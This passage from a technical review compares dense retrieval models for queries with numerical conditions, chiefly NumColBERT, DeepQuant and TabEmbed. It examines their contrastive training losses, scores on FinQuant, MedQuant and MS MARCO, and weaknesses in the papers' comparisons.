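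The training therefore has to improve the vectors as well. NumColBERT learns from the usual ColBERT loss, which compares whole documents, and from a numerical contrastive loss, which looks only at the query's quantity. For "companies with revenue above 1 billion USD", it averages the vectors of "1 billion USD" into one vector $\bar q$ and finds the most similar token in each document:

$$s(Q, D) = \max_j \; \bar q \cdot d_j$$

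The loss is low when documents with a suitable quantity have a higher $s$ than the other documents in the batch. During training, NumColBERT uses additional networks to predict the unit, mantissa, exponent and comparison from $\bar q$, much as DeepQuant does. It discards these networks after training.

Training still depends on an extractor, because the labels for numbers, units and conditions come from Almasian and colleagues' automatically annotated examples. Extraction errors can therefore affect what the model learns, but missing a number in one document no longer makes a search fail.

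On FinQuant, NumColBERT and DeepQuant both scored an nDCG@10 of 0.59. On MedQuant, NumColBERT scored 0.50 and DeepQuant 0.44. NumColBERT's FinQuant score fell to 0.545 without the gate, to 0.522 without the numerical contrastive loss and to 0.581 without the additional predictions.

NumColBERT stores documents the same way ColBERT does, so it works with PLAID, an existing program that compresses ColBERT's vectors and speeds up search. With PLAID at its most precise setting, an average query took 90 milliseconds, compared with 70 for ColBERT, and the index shrank from 5.1 to 1.4 GB with almost no loss of accuracy.

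### What the contrastive loss teaches

Fujimaki and Kato describe the numerical contrastive loss as pulling a query towards documents that satisfy its condition and away from those that don't. They tried several rules for deciding which documents count as matches. For the query about revenue above 1 billion dollars, the rules work like this:

| Quantity in the document | Unit only | Value only | Both |
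|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion dollars | Match | Match | Match |
| 500 million dollars | Match | No match | No match |
| 3 billion users | No match | Match | No match |
| **nDCG@10 on FinQuant** | **0.592** | **0.580** | **0.581** |

A fourth version, which used the unit and the value in two separate losses, scored 0.590. The rule that ignores the value scored highest, and its score is the one reported for the complete model. So the loss that produced NumColBERT's best result doesn't train the model to recognize that 2 billion satisfies the condition and 500 million doesn't. It also pulls the query's number towards wrong answers, since most wrong answers in the training examples have the right subject and unit but the wrong value.

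The differences between the rules are small, and Fujimaki and Kato found only one reliable difference in a significance test, between the unit-only rule and no contrastive loss. So the results don't show that ignoring the value is better than including it, but they give no evidence that including it helps.

If the contrastive loss mainly teaches units, the model probably learns to compare values from the ordinary ColBERT loss, because its training examples contrast sentences whose value meets the condition with sentences whose value doesn't. This training raised ColBERT's score on FinQuant from 0.303 to 0.50 without a gate or any special loss, which is about two-thirds of the total improvement to NumColBERT's 0.59. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with financial news rather than with numbers, but it supports the idea that ordinary embedding models do badly partly because their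 training rarely penalises a wrong number.

The importance of units also suggests that many of ColBERT's mistakes on FinQuant come from matching the wrong kind of quantity, such as a percentage instead of a price. A prescription search may benefit less from information about units, because nearly all the doses are in milligrams.

NumColBERT's training may also mislabel matches between quantities in different units. Under Fujimaki and Kato's definition, a 1 TB drive satisfies "over 500 GB". But the unit-only rule requires the same unit, and CQE doesn't convert terabytes to gigabytes, so training would presumably treat the drive as a mismatch.

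Fujimaki and Kato also plotted the vectors of the numbers in MedQuant's queries and found separate clusters for "less than", "equal to" and "greater than". They attribute the clusters to the contrastive loss and take them as evidence that the model encodes the meaning of a condition. A simpler explanation is that one of the additional networks learns to predict the comparison from the average of these vectors, which would produce clusters whether or not the search used them. The unit-only loss doesn't involve the comparison.

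On both FinQuant and MedQuant, NumColBERT was about as good as DeepQuant at searches with "equal to" and "greater than" conditions but worse at those with "less than". Deng and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary embedding models, so this training has reduced the problem but not removed it.

### Better design or better training?

NumColBERT's advantage looks different depending on which ColBERT it is compared with:

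| System | FinQuant | MedQuant |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ColBERT, earlier papers | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned ColBERT, Fujimaki and Kato | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| QColBERT, original result | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| QColBERT, rerun by Fujimaki and Kato | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| DeepQuant | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| NumColBERT | 0.59 | 0.50 |

NumColBERT scores 0.15 higher than the earlier fine-tuned ColBERT on FinQuant and 0.14 higher on MedQuant. It scores only 0.09 and 0.06 higher than a plain ColBERT that Fujimaki and Kato trained with the same settings. Better training of the same basic model therefore explains 40% of the gain over the earlier ColBERT on FinQuant and more than half of it on MedQuant. Their plain ColBERT also matches DeepQuant on MedQuant.

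The amount of training data may be one reason. Fujimaki and Kato generated 2.4 million training examples for FinQuant and 1.2 million for MedQuant, while Agrawal and colleagues list 200,000 and 150,000, respectively. Fujimaki and Kato also included examples with changed values, which Almasian and colleagues had left out when training their final models. No experiment separates the effect of these choices from that of the batch size or the number of passes through the data.

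The comparison between DeepQuant and NumColBERT is therefore inconclusive, since DeepQuant might also improve with twelve times as many examples. Fujimaki and Kato say they took DeepQuant's scores from the original paper because its code isn't publicly available, although Agrawal and colleagues link to a prototype. NumColBERT's lead over the retrained ColBERT is much firmer evidence, because the two models were trained under the same conditions and the difference was statistically significant on every measure in both tests.

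All of these scores, like QColBERT's, may drop only slightly when a model learns CQE's mistakes, because the tests were built partly with CQE.

### The cost to ordinary search

Making a model more sensitive to details can make it worse at general search, as Xu and colleagues found with image captions. Both groups checked for this with MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages and real queries from the Bing search engine. The table gives MRR@10:

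| Model | Trained on | MS MARCO | FinQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERT, Agrawal and colleagues | MS MARCO | 0.340 | 0.337 |
| DeepQuant | FinQuant | 0.210 | 0.734 |
| DeepQuant | Both | 0.332 | 0.731 |
| ColBERT, Fujimaki and Kato | MS MARCO | 0.376 | 0.373 |
| NumColBERT | FinQuant | 0.268 | 0.710 |
| NumColBERT | Both | 0.356 | 0.708 |

Fine-tuning only on FinQuant examples made both systems much worse at general search. Training on both collections recovered most of the loss and barely lowered performance on FinQuant, so the trade-off seems mild when the training data includes ordinary queries.

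Fujimaki and Kato write that NumColBERT keeps 95% of ColBERT's score on MS MARCO, while DeepQuant keeps 88%. They calculated DeepQuant's percentage by dividing its score of 0.332 by the 0.376 of their own ColBERT. But Agrawal and colleagues built DeepQuant from a weaker ColBERT that scored 0.340, and DeepQuant keeps 98% of that. NumColBERT scores higher on general search, but it also started higher and lost 0.020, compared with 0.008 for DeepQuant.

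It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from learning about numbers. The FinQuant training queries are short, repetitive and generated from templates, and training only on them could make any model worse at answering ordinary questions. Fine-tuning a plain ColBERT only on FinQuant and then testing it on MS MARCO would measure this effect, but neither group reports such a test.

A search company could avoid the trade-off by keeping two models. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using a simple classifier to send queries with quantities to DeepQuant and all others to a standard system.

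### Reading the number or guessing it

A search model can sometimes find documents that meet a numerical condition without using the numbers in them. If it has learned that surgeons are well paid, it can rank job advertisements for surgeons highly for "salary over 10 million yen" without comparing any salaries.

*Investigating the Performance of Dense Retrievers for Queries with Numerical Conditions* (Fujimaki, 2025) describes a test for this. The test uses a collection of job advertisements with salaries and another of films with box-office revenues. It shuffles the numbers within each collection, so that *Avatar*, for example, might have a revenue of 870 million dollars instead of 2.9 billion. The queries contain only numerical conditions, and shuffling doesn't change how many documents satisfy each one. A model that used only the numbers should therefore do equally well on the original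 and shuffled versions.

Fujimaki concludes that general knowledge about jobs affects the results and that knowledge about particular films affects them strongly. The models could distinguish close numbers from distant ones to some extent, but were poor at identifying which number is larger. Starting from a language model that specialises in numbers changed the results without improving them much.

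Those models had no special training on quantities, but shuffling would be just as useful for DeepQuant and NumColBERT, whose training sentences come from the same collections as the test sentences. A model could learn during training that a certain phone usually costs about 1,000 dollars and rank sentences about it accordingly. Neither paper reports such a test. The earlier finding that a ColBERT trained on medical examples lost only 0.06 on FinQuant suggests that memorised facts aren't the main reason these models improve, but shuffling the values would test this directly.

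### Can a single vector respect a condition?

DeepQuant and NumColBERT both depend on keeping a separate vector for the number, so their results don't show that a sentence embedding can be trained to respond to quantities. DeepQuant has to compare individual quantities, and NumColBERT's gate enlarges one term of a sum. Pooling combines the token vectors into one, which leaves no separate term to enlarge. A model could give the number more weight during pooling, but that would make the embedding less sensitive to the subject.

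Several projects from 2026 address parts of this problem. *CONE* (Shrestha, Pyayt and Gubanov, 2026) presents a transformer that embeds numbers, ranges and bell-shaped distributions in a way that preserves the distances between them. This should help with finding a value near 15, but distance alone isn't enough for a condition such as "over 15".

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Numerical Constraint-Aware Dense Retrieval with Two-Phase Contrastive Learning*, address numerical conditions directly. They wrote more than 6,500 queries about health care, finance, education, sports and films, and found that the best existing vector-based search models satisfied the numerical condition only 16.3% of the time. Their model, NC-Retriever, writes numbers in a consistent format and trains in two phases, first using other queries' matches as negatives and then using increasingly difficult negatives. It improved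 recall@10 by 66% and precision@10 by 78% over the best existing methods. These gains are relative, so absolute results could still be poor, since a 78% improvement would raise a precision of 0.20 only to 0.36.

The most detailed evidence for single vectors comes from TabEmbed, the model by Qiang and colleagues whose similarity scores rise sharply at a threshold. They fine-tuned Qwen3 embedding models on 500,000 examples of searches with conditions and 100,000 examples of predicting a missing column. A typical query is for records with an active status and a price below 50.25. The negatives are table rows that a standard embedding model scores as similar to the query but that break the condition. Training uses the standard contrastive loss, and the model has no special vector for numbers, no extractor and no gate.

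They tested the models on 30,000 queries over about 1.4 million table rows, each written out as sentences such as "The price is 42." The nDCG@10 more than doubled at every size:

| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.306 | 0.656 |
| 4 billion | 0.358 | 0.743 |
| 8 billion | 0.342 | 0.758 |

The smallest trained model did far better than the largest untrained one, so the training examples mattered more than size. The method worked outside Qwen3 too, improving an encoder-based model from Jina AI by 20 points on an overall score that also includes the prediction task.

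This training also made the embedding less vulnerable to dilution. In the earlier test with 30 irrelevant columns added to each row, TabEmbed's MRR@10 stayed above 0.75. In the examples Qiang and colleagues plotted, similarity to the query "Age is 25" peaked at 25, and similarity to a range query stayed high only within the range.

Conditions on numbers were still the hardest. The smallest model's nDCG@10 was 0.846 for conditions on categories, 0.660 for a mixture of the two and 0.464 for conditions on numbers alone. It also did worse with two or three numerical conditions than with one. Some of the 0.464 must come from finding rows with the right column, since many of those rows will satisfy a broad condition such as "less than 50.25" by chance.

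Numbers are also much easier to find in these rows than in a clinical note. Every row in both training and testing has the form "The [column] is [value]", so the number always appears next to the name of what it measures. A note might read "started on 5, now 10 bd, stop if dizzy". Qiang and colleagues varied the wording of a few queries, from database code to casual questions, and found that the embeddings of the different versions stayed close together. They didn't vary the wording of the rows. The program that writes out the rows also rounds to two decimal places by default, so a dose of 0.004 mg would become 0.

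TabEmbed shows that contrastive training can make a single vector sensitive to numerical conditions in uniform text. A test on ordinary prose would need sentences like those in FinQuant, with the drug or product varying as well as the number. It would also need a general search test such as MS MARCO to measure how much general search performance the embedding loses.
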